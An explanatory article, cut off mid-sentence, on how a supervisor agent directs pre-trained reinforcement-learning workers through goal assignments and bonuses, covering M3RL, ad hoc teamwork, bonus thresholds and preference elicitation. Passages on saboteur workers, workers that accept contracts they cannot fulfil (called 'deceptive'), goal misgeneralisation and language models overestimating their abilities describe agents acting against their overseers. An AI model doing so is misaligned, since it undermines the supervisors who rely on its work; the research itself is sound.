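# Directing pre-trained agents with unknown or non-cooperative objectives through goal assignment

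## The supervisor's problem: agents it did not train and cannot retrain

Directing pre-trained agents by assigning them goals is a problem in multi-agent artificial intelligence, which studies systems where several programs or robots act in one environment. One agent, the supervisor, is responsible for a joint result that other agents, the workers, must produce. Other people trained the workers, and the supervisor cannot alter them. It may not know what aims the workers acquired in training or how well they can achieve those aims. It can assign each worker a goal, sometimes promise a bonus for reaching it, and observe what happens.

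*Goals are Enough* (Dey, Perepu and Das, 2023) studies this problem in a mobile network. One slice of the network, a reserved share of its capacity, carries video calls, a low-latency service for critical uses, and traffic from large numbers of small connected devices. One learned controller sets packet priority, which decides whose data goes first, and another sets the maximum bit rate. Both settings affect video call quality and packet loss in the other two services. Giving video higher priority improves the calls but may cause the low-latency service to lose some packets. Giving the low-latency service a higher bit rate reduces its losses but may degrade the other services. Both controllers use the training method from *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for intent-based service assurance in cellular networks* (Perepu, Martins and colleagues, 2022), but neither learned to take the other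 into account. Each observes only the overall effect of the other's actions, and may discard it as noise. When Dey and colleagues ran the two at once towards the same targets, the network did not settle. To fix this, they added a third agent that sends each controller its own targets.

The problem also arises in Open RAN, a standard for building mobile networks from different suppliers' parts, which lets third parties install control programs called xApps. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe three ways xApps can conflict. Two xApps may set the same parameter, which an operator can spot from their configuration. They may set different parameters that affect the same measure, as when one allocates radio resources, another changes transmit power, and both shift download speed. Or one parameter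 may have a hidden effect on another. Sharma and colleagues found no standard mechanism for detecting or resolving such conflicts. Correcting every conflict is not obviously the right policy either. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with four xApps, a selective rule corrected 19.8 per cent of conflict episodes and produced 3.9 times the net benefit per intervention of a rule that always corrected.

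### Rewards, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The standard mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

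An ordinary policy is designed for one fixed reward, while a goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as a second input, so the same warehouse robot drives to a shelf or to the loading bay depending on the goal it receives. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) writes a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. The goal is usually a state to reach, though some systems accept a sentence in ordinary language.

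The supervisor directs a worker through that second input. Research on goal-conditioned policies has mostly taken the goal as given, as Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, and has left open who decides which agent gets which goal and when to revise the choice. Feudal reinforcement learning, which dates from 1992, does have an upper level that picks sub-goals and a lower level that carries them out. But both levels belong to one agent, and the lower level has no competing aims because it earns its reward for reaching whatever sub-goal it receives.

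### The formal problem

Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, who trained a manager to assign goals and bonuses to simulated workers, supply a formal statement that covers most of the cases. There are N workers and a set of goals. Each worker i has its own Markov decision process and its own policy, which maps its state and a goal to an action. The supervisor observes what the workers do and has no access to what drives them. At time t it offers worker i a contract: an assigned goal $g_i^t$ and a bonus $b_i^t$ for reaching it. If $v_g$ is the value to the supervisor of goal g, its reward at each step is

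$$r^t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{g}\mathbb{1}[\text{worker } i \text{ reaches } g]\;\mathbb{1}[g=g_i^t]\;(v_g-b_i^t)$$

where each bracketed condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. A goal worth 3, reached under a promised bonus of 1, brings in 2. The same goal reached by a worker with a different assignment brings in nothing. The supervisor has to choose contracts that maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Setting every bonus to zero gives goal assignment without payment, and a goal that merely prepares the way for another can have a value of zero.

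The statement leaves out interactions between workers. It gives each worker a separate decision process, so a worker's next state depends only on its own state and action. In the mobile network, the difficulty is that workers interfere with one another. Modeling that case requires transitions that depend on all the workers' actions together, as in a Markov game, the usual multi-agent formalism.

The supervisor may not know four things about a worker. The first is its preference, meaning how much it values reaching each goal, not counting any bonus. Shu and Tian represent this as a number $u_{ig}$ between zero and some maximum. The second is its skill, the probability that it reaches a goal it is trying to reach. The third is its intention, the goal it is currently pursuing, which may not be the one it was assigned. The fourth is whether it is still learning.

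It is hard to tell from outside why an agent has failed to do what it was assigned. Suppose a supervisor sends a robot to the loading bay and it never arrives. The robot's own reward may favour another destination, in which case a bonus might help. It may head for the bay every time but be unable to open the door, in which case a bonus won't help and the supervisor should send another robot. It may have been finishing another task when the instruction came, or it may have managed the trip last week and changed since. Shu and Tian make this difficulty explicit by never telling the manager whether a worker has committed to its assigned goal. The manager can only check afterwards whether the goal the worker reached matches the one assigned.

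The supervisor cannot retrain the worker, but the worker may still change its own policy, by a method the supervisor does not know. A frozen worker, whose policy no longer changes, can still react to what happens around it. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of flocking, where each animal or robot follows a fixed rule but its neighbours' movements still steer it. Old observations of a frozen worker stay valid, so the supervisor can accumulate them, but observations of a learning worker become outdated, and the supervisor's own assignments may be part of what that worker is learning from.

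### Why joint training does not apply

The usual way to get several learning agents to cooperate is to train them together. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the agents learn together from a shared reward. In the standard model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, each agent must act on only a partial view of the situation. Most current methods use information about the whole team during training and then let each agent act alone, which is known as centralised training with decentralised execution.

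Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) observe in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* that all this assumes one learning algorithm controls every agent. In the supervisor's case, nobody has that control. Dey and colleagues say that retraining the whole system for every new component is often infeasible because of the time and cost. Joint training of xApps would also require rival vendors to collaborate during development, which Sharma and colleagues doubt is realistic. A common reward does not help either if the designer cannot give it to the agents. Shu and Tian's workers already have their own rewards, and the supervisor can add to them only by promising a bonus.

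Mirsky and colleagues report that agents which MARL has trained to work well as a team often do badly with partners they have not met. Wang and colleagues found this when they trained teams with five standard algorithms to build a pool of unfamiliar teammates for their experiments. Teams trained with different algorithms were incompatible, and even teams trained with the same algorithm settled on conflicting conventions. A worker may therefore be competent and fully cooperative in its original team, yet still be a poor partner in a new one.

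### Ad hoc teamwork and the shared objective

The closest research field to this problem is ad hoc teamwork, which studies how an agent can cooperate with teammates it has not met, trained with or agreed anything with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to Bowling and McCracken (2005) and its formal definition to Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. The 2010 paper opens with strangers in a park who run to help an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has a phone or who can do first aid, and they may not share a language. The paper challenges researchers to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks they can all contribute to.

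Stone and colleagues also proposed a test. An evaluator draws a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with the candidate agent and records the score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and teams, and the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Only the candidate varies, and the evaluator may not improve the other members. Stone and colleagues write that a limited teammate simply "is what it is", since it may be old software or somebody else's.

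Mirsky and colleagues later set out three assumptions that define the field:

- *No prior coordination.* The agents have had no chance to train together or agree on roles before the task begins.
- *No control over teammates.* The newcomer can influence the others through its own actions, but it cannot change their policies, including any ability they have to learn.
- *A common objective.* Teammates may have private aims too, provided these do not conflict with the shared task. A footballer with a scoring bonus in his contract still wants the team to win.

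The supervisor's situation fully satisfies the assumption of no prior coordination. It also satisfies the assumption of no control in the most important sense, because the supervisor cannot change the workers' policies, although its ability to assign goals gives it more authority than an ordinary teammate. The assumption of a common objective fails. Left alone, Shu and Tian's workers each pursue the task they prefer, and if they all prefer the same one, the rest of the project gets no work done on it. Better coordination would not solve this, because the workers do not share the goal of finishing the project.

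Ad hoc teamwork research has contributed little on this point. The field's definition allows agents to have different rewards, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues find that the vast majority of existing work gives every agent the same one. They distinguish cases where a teammate's goals overlap with an agent's fully, partly or not at all. If one agent gains only from apples and the other only from oranges, they will not lift an apple that is too heavy for one, however skilled both are at working with strangers. Taylor-Davies and colleagues' method teaches an agent to recognise such cases and work alone. A supervisor with a budget could instead offer the orange-picker a bonus for apples, giving it a reason to help lift them.

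Mirsky and colleagues place Shu and Tian's work outside ad hoc teamwork, under the confusingly similar name "ad hoc teaming", because its manager assigns tasks and pays agents to do them. The literature does not apply this distinction consistently. Dey and colleagues list all three assumptions of ad hoc teamwork, including a common objective, but call their controllers self-interested in the same paper. That term fits loosely at best. Although each controller acts only on its own training, it works towards whatever target it receives, without payment.

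### Obedient, self-interested and hostile workers

A supervisor's options depend on how its workers' aims relate to the joint result. An obedient but unfamiliar worker pursues any goal it receives, as far as it is able, so its preferences don't affect the outcome and paying it a bonus would waste money. The supervisor still has to learn what the worker can do, and decide who does what and when to change the assignment.

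Lee and colleagues show how much this can help in a deliberately simple game. Identical agents each choose a lane, with as many lanes as agents, and any two in the same lane collide. If the agents cannot tell themselves apart in advance, symmetry means they can do no better than choose at random. Each agent then collides with a probability of one half in a team of two, rising towards 63 per cent in very large teams. A coordinator that assigns each agent its own lane removes every collision. Fixed roles would work equally well unless the right assignment depended on something that no agent could see. In a second version with four agents, the correct lanes changed every 25 steps, and a coordinator that sent assignments less often left agents following outdated ones. Because the agents' policies are frozen, their responses to a signal do not shift, so the coordinator faces a stable learning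 problem. The game tests goal assignment under the most favourable conditions, with a single operator and a reward that everyone shares.

A self-interested worker pursues an assigned goal only if doing so serves its own reward, so its preferences matter as much as its skills. The supervisor spends least when it matches each worker with a useful goal that the worker already favours and can reach. Where no such match exists, it can offer a bonus, paid from its own return, to cover the difference between the worker's reward for the assigned goal and for its favourite. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, but they often assume that they know the agents' utility functions, which the supervisor does not. Paying only for results gives the supervisor some protection, because a worker that accepts a contract for a goal it cannot reach, as some of Shu and Tian's do, collects no bonus.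 Such a worker still uses up time in which another might have succeeded.

A hostile worker gains when the joint result fails. Most of the literature excludes such workers by definition. Wang and colleagues assume that agents outside their control do not work against the team, and Mirsky and colleagues allow private goals only if they are not purely adversarial to the common one. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) identified only one earlier study of ad hoc teamwork with adversaries, and attributed this gap to the field's assumption of full cooperation.

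Shu and Tian's formalism doesn't cover such a worker either. It caps every preference, so a bonus above the cap will make any goal the worker's first choice, even if the supervisor loses money. A saboteur's gain from failure has no such cap, and the saboteur can take the bonus for one goal while spoiling another. Assignments and bonuses are therefore much less effective against a saboteur. The supervisor can still monitor the worker and keep it away from any goal that other goals depend on, but at first it can't distinguish a hostile worker that fails on purpose from an honest one that lacks the skill.

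## How a worker responds to an assigned goal

An obedient worker and a self-interested one may carry out the same instruction in the same way for different reasons. The obedient worker acts on the goal because its policy takes the goal as an input, while the self-interested worker first compares the goal with others it could pursue.

### Following a goal and choosing one

Goal-conditioned training produces the obedient response. In the standard version, which Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) set out in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, the reward itself depends on the goal:

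$$r(s,a,g)=\mathbb{1}\left[\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2\le\delta\right]$$

Here φ(s) is the part of the state that the goal describes, such as the position of a box, and δ is a tolerance. The worker receives a reward of 1 when the box is within δ of its goal position, and 0 otherwise. Every goal gives the same reward, so the worker has no preference among goals that could conflict with its instructions. The mobile-network controllers that Dey and colleagues direct respond to their targets in the same way.

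Shu and Tian give their self-interested workers a different reward. In the notation of the previous section, worker i earns the following from goal g at time t:

$$r_{ig}^t=\left(u_{ig}+\mathbb{1}[g=g_i^t]\,b_i^t\right)\mathbb{1}[\text{worker } i \text{ reaches } g]$$

The worker receives its own value $u_{ig}$ for any goal it reaches, assigned or not, but receives the bonus only for reaching the goal in its contract. A failed attempt earns nothing. Ignoring the contract carries no penalty, and if the bonus is zero, the assigned goal drops out of the formula and the assignment has no effect.

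The worker still has to decide which goal to pursue, and Shu and Tian describe two rules for this. Under the utility rule, it picks the goal that would be worth most once reached:

$$I_i^t=\arg\max_g\;\left(u_{ig}+\mathbb{1}[g=g_i^t]\,b_i^t\right)$$

Under the expected-return rule, it picks the goal with the highest expected discounted reward, which also takes account of the chance of success and the delay:

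$$I_i^t=\arg\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_i^t\,r_{ig}^t\right]$$

Shu and Tian associate the expected-return rule with a rational worker that knows its own skills. But they based their experiments on the utility rule, which they consider more realistic because a worker may misjudge its skills or be dishonest about them.

### The smallest sufficient bonus

Suppose the supervisor wants a worker to pursue goal g, and the worker's best alternative is goal h. Under the utility rule the worker switches when $u_g+b>u_h$, so the bonus must satisfy

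$$b>u_h-u_g$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the worker already prefers g and needs no bonus. If b equals the gap, the worker is indifferent. Shu and Tian always set the largest bonus above the maximum value a worker's own preferences can take. The largest bonus is 2 when those values are 0 or 1, and 4 in a variant where they range from 0 to 3.

The expected-return rule brings in skill. Take the simplest case, where the worker makes one attempt, delay does not matter, and $p_g$ and $p_h$ are its chances of reaching the two goals. It switches when $p_g(u_g+b)>p_h u_h$, which gives

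$$b>\frac{p_h}{p_g}\,u_h-u_g$$

If the worker is equally good at both goals, the probabilities cancel and the required bonus is the same as under the utility rule. If it is worse at the assigned goal, the bonus has to be larger because the worker will collect it less often, and if it is better, the bonus can be smaller or zero. As $p_g$ approaches zero, the required bonus grows without limit, so no fixed bonus is certain to work on every worker.

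Delay also raises the bonus a worker needs. If a goal takes T steps to reach, discounting multiplies its value by $\gamma^T$. Suppose a worker has a discount factor of 0.95, is equally good at collecting wood and stone, values wood at 1 and stone at 0, and needs ten more steps to reach stone than wood. It will go for stone only if the bonus exceeds 1.67, whereas the utility rule would put the threshold at 1.

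Both derivations assume that the worker's policy can respond to a bonus. Most of Shu and Tian's workers are hand-written programs that apply the utility rule directly. For one experiment, they instead trained 40 workers by reinforcement learning and gave each one an input showing the reward on offer, which varied at random during training. A frozen worker that never had such an input cannot take a bonus into account, however large it is.

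In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that a single score for each goal describes the choices of simple trained agents quite well. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, or one shape and then another. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had given the agents no guidance on such choices, but one score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the pairs held back for testing.

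In Brown and Young's model, the probability of choosing one object over another rises smoothly with the difference between their scores. If a bonus were added to the lower-scoring object's score, there would be no threshold at which the agent's choice switched. The agent would choose that object half the time if the bonus equaled the gap, and more often if it were larger. Brown and Young offered their agents no bonuses, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests offering somewhat more than the calculated minimum.

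### A worked example with wood and stone

A map holds one unit of wood and one of stone, each worth 3 to the supervisor. Two workers both value wood at 1 and stone at 0. The supervisor can offer a bonus of 1 or 2, as in Shu and Tian's basic experiment. Under the utility rule, a bonus of 1 is enough to get either worker to collect wood, which it already prefers. The same bonus for stone would only make the worker indifferent between the two, so the supervisor has to offer 2 for stone.

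The supervisor's expected gain from each contract is the worker's success rate multiplied by what remains of the 3 after the bonus:

| | Success rate, wood | Gain, wood (bonus 1) | Success rate, stone | Gain, stone (bonus 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Worker 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Sending worker 1 to wood and worker 2 to stone yields 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9, while the reverse yields 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The second plan is better even though worker 1 is the best wood collector, because worker 2 is nearly as good at wood and almost useless at stone. The two workers have the same preferences, so the supervisor can't use those to find the better plan. It can use their skills if it compares both workers on both tasks instead of first giving the wood job to whoever does it best.

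With obedient workers and no bonuses, the same two plans would yield 3.0 and 4.2. The second plan is better in either case, but with bonuses it yields only 2.2, because the supervisor expects to pay 2.0 to workers who would both rather collect wood.

If the workers follow the expected-return rule, worker 1 needs a bonus of more than 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 to try for stone, so the bonus of 2 still works and the better plan still yields 2.2. Worker 2 would need more than 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the supervisor would lose over 5 each time worker 2 succeeded. If the supervisor offers only 2, worker 2 expects 0.2 from stone and 0.8 from wood, so it goes for the wood and competes with worker 1 for the only unit. The supervisor gains nothing from any wood worker 2 collects, because worker 2's contract was for stone, so the inferior plan now yields at most 1.8.

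### Accepting without delivering

Under the utility rule, worker 2 accepts the stone contract because 2 for stone exceeds 1 for wood, and then fails nine times out of ten. The rule doesn't include the success rate, so the worker would sign even if it had no chance of success. In Shu and Tian's simulation, a worker with no chance takes the shortest route to the nearest stone and performs the "collect" action, but doesn't collect the stone. This can happen often in their harder settings, where each worker can dig up only one of four resources and may prefer one of the other three.

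Shu and Tian describe these workers as deceptive, but the behaviour does not require intent to deceive. An honest worker unaware of its own limits would act the same way.

Paying only on success does nothing to discourage a worker that follows the utility rule, because that worker ignores the possibility of failure when it chooses. Under the expected-return rule, the same payment terms screen out the unskilled, who turn down contracts they are unlikely to fulfil. Acceptance therefore tells the supervisor something about skill in one case and only about preference in the other. (Neither rule lets a worker choose how hard to try, which is the problem that economists' hidden-action contracts address.)

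A worker can also fall between the two rules if it considers its chances of success but misjudges them. Suppose worker 2 believes it can collect stone half the time. It then needs a bonus above 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so it accepts the offer of 2 but still delivers only one time in ten. The minimum bonus depends on the worker's beliefs about its chances, even though the supervisor's return depends on the actual chances.

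In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found this combination in language models. They offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore break even, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but given those estimates, their decisions were roughly those that would maximise expected utility.

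Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers and its profits had risen, mainly because it had become more cautious, not better at predicting which tasks it could do. GPT 4.1 barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had successors, and Barkan and colleagues note that calibration could improve quickly. Their contracts were also stricter than Shu and Tian's. A $1 penalty gives a risk-neutral model reason to decline any task where it puts its chance of success below half. If failure carried no penalty and the model had no better use for its time, it would have reason to accept a task with even a slim chance of success.

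### Where obedience ends

A goal-conditioned worker can fail to pursue its assigned goal even though it does not compare that goal with alternatives. Its goal input often accepts any goal in the right format, including goals unlike any in its training. Yang and colleagues tested simulated robot arms and hands on such goals. In one task, the training data showed the arm pushing a box only on the right side of a table, and the test goals were on the left. Over 26 tasks of this general kind, the best method reached 91.2 per cent of goals within the training range and 70.9 per cent of those outside it. Plain imitation of recorded behaviour fell from 59.5 to 21.7 per cent. These methods date from 2023, but a supervisor that has to use existing workers may well have to direct old ones.

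A worker can fail at an assigned goal because of a gap in its training as small as one grid square. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes an agent that planned routes through a grid of four rooms using a learned model of the grid. Each training episode had ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded moves started from the goal square. The model placed that square 10.5 squares from its true position, and the planner never succeeded. After the experimenters let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, it succeeded every time. The model had looked perfect on the usual accuracy tests throughout, so a worker's developer might not know of such a fault.

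Even goals well inside the training range can be unreachable. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) trained the same type of agent 20 times on an open 8×8 grid, changing only the random seed. Average success was 44 per cent, and individual agents ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Dash traced where each policy led from every square. For some goals, the policy did not step onto the goal from any neighbouring square, so the agent could not reach it from anywhere else. For others, the agent got stuck on another square or in a loop. A bonus would not help an agent that keeps ending up at the wrong square, though to a supervisor it may look as if the agent prefers that square. If the supervisor can put the worker next to the goal, Dash's results suggest a simple check, which is to see whether the worker takes the last step.

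A worker may also reach goals reliably even when the assigned goal has little effect on what it does. This is a common problem with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that act on camera images and a written instruction. If each scene in the training data goes with a single task, the policy can infer the task from the image alone. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot given random letters as its instruction still went to pick up the salad dressing, as it had in training.

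Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Encoded but Not in Control* by asking four robot policies for a different object that was in plain view and within reach. The policies had succeeded in at least 98 per cent of trials with their original instructions. With the new instructions, they went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of simulated trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 per cent. Jiang and colleagues could read the name of the newly requested object from the policies' internal activity, so the policies had encoded the instruction but rarely acted on it.

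Changing the instruction and watching for a change in behaviour is not a sufficient test either. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six such policies. When asked for a new object, three of them kept returning to the place associated with the scene's original task. The other three responded to the request, but mostly by reaching for the place where the requested object had been during training. A supervisor could easily mistake that for obedience until somebody moved the object. When Zhang and colleagues moved it, the best of the six policies reached it in 42 of 200 episodes. They more than doubled that policy's success rate without retraining by adjusting how the instruction influenced its actions, but this required access to the policy's internals, which a supervisor using somebody else's worker may not have.

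Training can also leave a worker with aims that its developers did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent stops performing well. Brown and Young's agents were still attracted to features of their first training goal after a second round of training on a different goal. A worker retrained for a new job may therefore keep some of its old preferences. Those agents had no goal input, so their results do not show how strongly old preferences compete with an explicit instruction.

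Finally, a worker may reach the assigned goal by means the supervisor would not have chosen. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) identifies one cause in contrastive reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent on the states it later reached in past episodes. A fall or collision ends the episode and cuts short the list of later states, but the method rescales what is left as though nothing were missing. As a result, it can rate an action that gets a robot to its goal and keeps it upright no higher than one that gets it there but tips it over moments later. Shu and Tian's supervisor pays when the worker arrives, so it would pay in full for either action and learn of the fall only when it next needed the robot.

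## Estimating a worker's preferences and skills from its behaviour

To choose assignments and bonuses, a supervisor needs estimates of each worker's preferences and skills. It can infer these from where the worker goes, which offers it accepts and what it delivers, since it can't look them up or rely on the worker's own account. Researchers have made such estimates by recording past contracts, varying the offers to see when behaviour changes, and comparing the worker with agents whose rewards are known.

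### A record of past contracts

Shu and Tian's supervisor keeps a table for each worker, which they call its performance history. The entry $\rho_{igb}^t$ estimates the probability that worker i reaches goal g within t steps of signing a contract with bonus b. Every entry starts at zero. A signed contract ends when the worker reaches the goal or the supervisor changes the assignment. The supervisor then updates the entry for that goal, that bonus and the number of steps the contract lasted:

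$$\rho\leftarrow 0.9\,\rho+0.1\,x$$

Here x is 1 if the worker reached the goal and 0 if it did not. A first success raises the entry to 0.1, a second to 0.19 and a third to 0.271. After n successes in a row the entry is $1-0.9^n$, so even a worker that never fails needs seven successes to pass 0.5. A low entry may therefore reflect a short record rather than a poor worker.

The fixed weight of 0.1 also limits how precise an estimate can become, however long the record. If a worker succeeds half the time, its entry keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, which makes it about as precise as a plain average over 19 attempts. But the fixed weight also lets the table track changes in a worker's skills, because each outcome loses half its influence after about seven more attempts.

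Recording the bonus helps the supervisor tell preference from skill. With the two bonuses in Shu and Tian's basic experiment, the entries for a stone contract would tend towards these values:

| Worker | Success rate, bonus 1 | Success rate, bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers stone and can dig it | High | High |
| Prefers wood but can dig stone | Uncertain, since the offer only matches wood | High |
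| Cannot dig stone | Zero | Zero |

A bonus of 2 outweighs any preference these workers can have, so failure despite that bonus suggests that the worker lacks the skill. The last row is not enough to tell whether the worker likes stone, but the supervisor doesn't need to know that.

A zero in the table is harder to interpret when there are few observations. The supervisor may never have offered that contract, the worker may have refused it every time, or the worker may have signed and failed. The table doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't count attempts. The bandit algorithms that inspired it do count them, and use the count to give extra trials to rarely tried options.

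A neural network condenses the table into 128 numbers, which the supervisor uses to tell workers apart. Shu and Tian also tried identifying workers by their movements over the previous 20 episodes, but the supervisor then learned far more slowly. They point out that past movements depend on past assignments. If the supervisor has sent a worker only to collect wood, its movements over 20 episodes contain little information about how well it would collect stone.

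### Predicting the next action

In one of Shu and Tian's settings, each worker's preference changes at random every episode, so a worker's contract history helps the supervisor judge its skill but not its current preference. The supervisor therefore has a second component, the mind tracker, which is a recurrent network that updates a running summary at every step using the worker's state, action, assigned goal and promised bonus. It multiplies each number in the summary by a weight between 0 and 1 calculated from the worker's history, so the supervisor can interpret the same movement differently for different workers.

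Nobody tells the tracker what the worker wants. Shu and Tian train it to predict the worker's next action by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat{\pi}\left(a_i^t\mid s_i^t,g_i^t,b_i^t,m_i^{t-1}\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the tracker gave to the action the worker actually took, and $m_i^{t-1}$ is the weighted summary from the step before. Workers in the resource-collection task have five possible actions. Spreading the probability evenly over them gives a loss of 1.61, while giving the correct action a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

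Suppose a worker has a contract for stone, with wood to its left and stone to its right. To predict which way it will turn, the network has to retain any evidence from the worker's earlier steps of which resource it is trying to collect. The network's summary should therefore contain information about intention, even though no training example was labelled with an intention. The summary does not list preferences and skills as separate numbers, so the supervisor's network can use it to choose contracts, but a person could not read a preference gap from it and calculate a bonus.

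*Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) tested whether predicting an agent's actions is enough to reveal its goal. A helper saw only the first four steps of four earlier episodes, each with a different layout of a 7×7 grid with four possible goals. It then decided whether to open a shortcut through a wall for the agent, for a small penalty. A helper that saw none of these steps averaged a return of −4.82, and one that knew the agent's true goal averaged −4.48. A helper first trained to predict the agent's actions averaged −4.59, closing about two-thirds of the gap. A helper first trained on labelled goals achieved the same result.

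The helper's task was easier than a supervisor's in one important way, because the helper never had to distinguish an agent that did not want a goal from one that could not reach it. Keurulainen and colleagues used only four types of agent, one for each goal, and had trained each to take the shortest route to its goal.

### Holding a random goal for a whole episode

A supervisor has to assign goals it does not currently favour to find out whether a worker could reach them. Reinforcement learning agents usually explore by choosing at random with a small probability ε at every time step. This works badly for goals that take many steps to reach. With ε at 0.1, a contract that needs 20 steps has a 12 per cent chance of avoiding a random draw. A randomly assigned goal would usually last a single step before the supervisor returned to its normal choice, so the worker's failure to reach it would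 not be evidence about the worker's skill or preference.

Shu and Tian instead explore separately for each worker. At the start of an episode, the supervisor assigns each worker a random goal with probability ε and keeps that goal until the episode ends. If the worker fails, it probably could not reach the goal or did not want to pursue it for the bonus offered. The bonus may vary during the episode because the supervisor still explores bonuses at each step.

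Shu and Tian compared per-worker exploration with step-by-step exploration, with ε at 0.1. In one test, the skills of the worker population changed drastically several times during training, and the supervisor was not told. Per-worker exploration recovered faster and reached higher rewards when a change was large enough to require a different plan. In another test, new workers replaced 75 per cent of the team every 2,000 episodes. Step-by-step exploration never matched per-worker exploration in this test, although the two had done about equally well with a fixed population.

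With four goals and a worker that takes part in every episode, per-worker exploration tries each goal once every 40 episodes on average, or 50 times before the team changes. That is enough to build up a record, but exploration continues to reduce the reward even after the supervisor knows its workers well, because it still gives one in ten of them a random goal. Shu and Tian say this is why their supervisor gets a slightly lower reward than one given the workers' true types.

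### Narrowing the possibilities with offers

The performance history needs many contracts partly because it updates each entry separately. A success at a bonus of 1 does not change the entry for a bonus of 2, even though a worker that accepts the lower bonus should also accept the higher one. A supervisor that relies on this regularity can learn much faster.

Suppose a worker can collect wood and stone equally well but prefers wood by 3.3, and the supervisor knows only that this gap is between 0 and 8. The supervisor offers 4 for stone and the worker accepts, so the gap is below 4. The worker then refuses 2 and 3, and accepts 3.5. Each offer halves the range, so after four offers the supervisor knows that the gap is between 3 and 3.5, and can be confident that the worker will accept 3.5.

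Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, extend this idea from one number to a separate reward for every state in a Markov decision process. They call the task policy teaching. In one of their examples, parents want a child to come straight home from school without stopping at the park. The parents can attach payments to places along the way, within a limited budget, and the child plans its route using its own rewards plus the payments. The parents know how the child's actions lead from one place to another, but not how much it enjoys the park or dislikes the road.

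The simplest version of the method aims at one particular policy. It appears in a companion paper, Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, and runs as follows:

1. Observe the worker's current policy and keep every reward function under which that policy would be optimal.
2. Choose one of them as a guess. Calculate affordable payments that would make the desired policy optimal if the guess were right, with a margin of at least ε over any alternative action.
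3. Offer the payments and observe the new policy.
4. If it is the desired policy, stop. If not, discard every reward function that fails to explain the new policy and return to step 2. If no remaining candidate would lead to the desired policy within the budget, give up.

Step 1 uses a result from Ng and Russell (2000). A policy π is optimal for rewards R if, for every action a,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

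$(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under π. Multiplying it by $P_\pi-P_a$ compares the expected value of the next state under π with that under action a. The inequality therefore requires that the worker could not do better in any state by switching to a for one step. After the worker is offered payments Δ, its new policy must satisfy the same condition with R + Δ in place of R, which gives a new set of inequalities.

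Each wrong guess about the worker's reward function rules out a small hypercube of reward functions around it. The payments left a margin of ε, so any reward function close enough to the guess would also have led the worker to follow the desired policy, which it did not do. Only a finite number of these hypercubes fit in the space of possible rewards, so the process must end, though it could take a very long time.

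Choosing the guess at the centroid, the centre of mass of the remaining possibilities, gives a much better bound. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any straight cut through the centroid of a convex region leaves at least a fraction 1/e of its volume on each side. Each wrong guess therefore removes at least 37 per cent of what remains, and the number of rounds is at most

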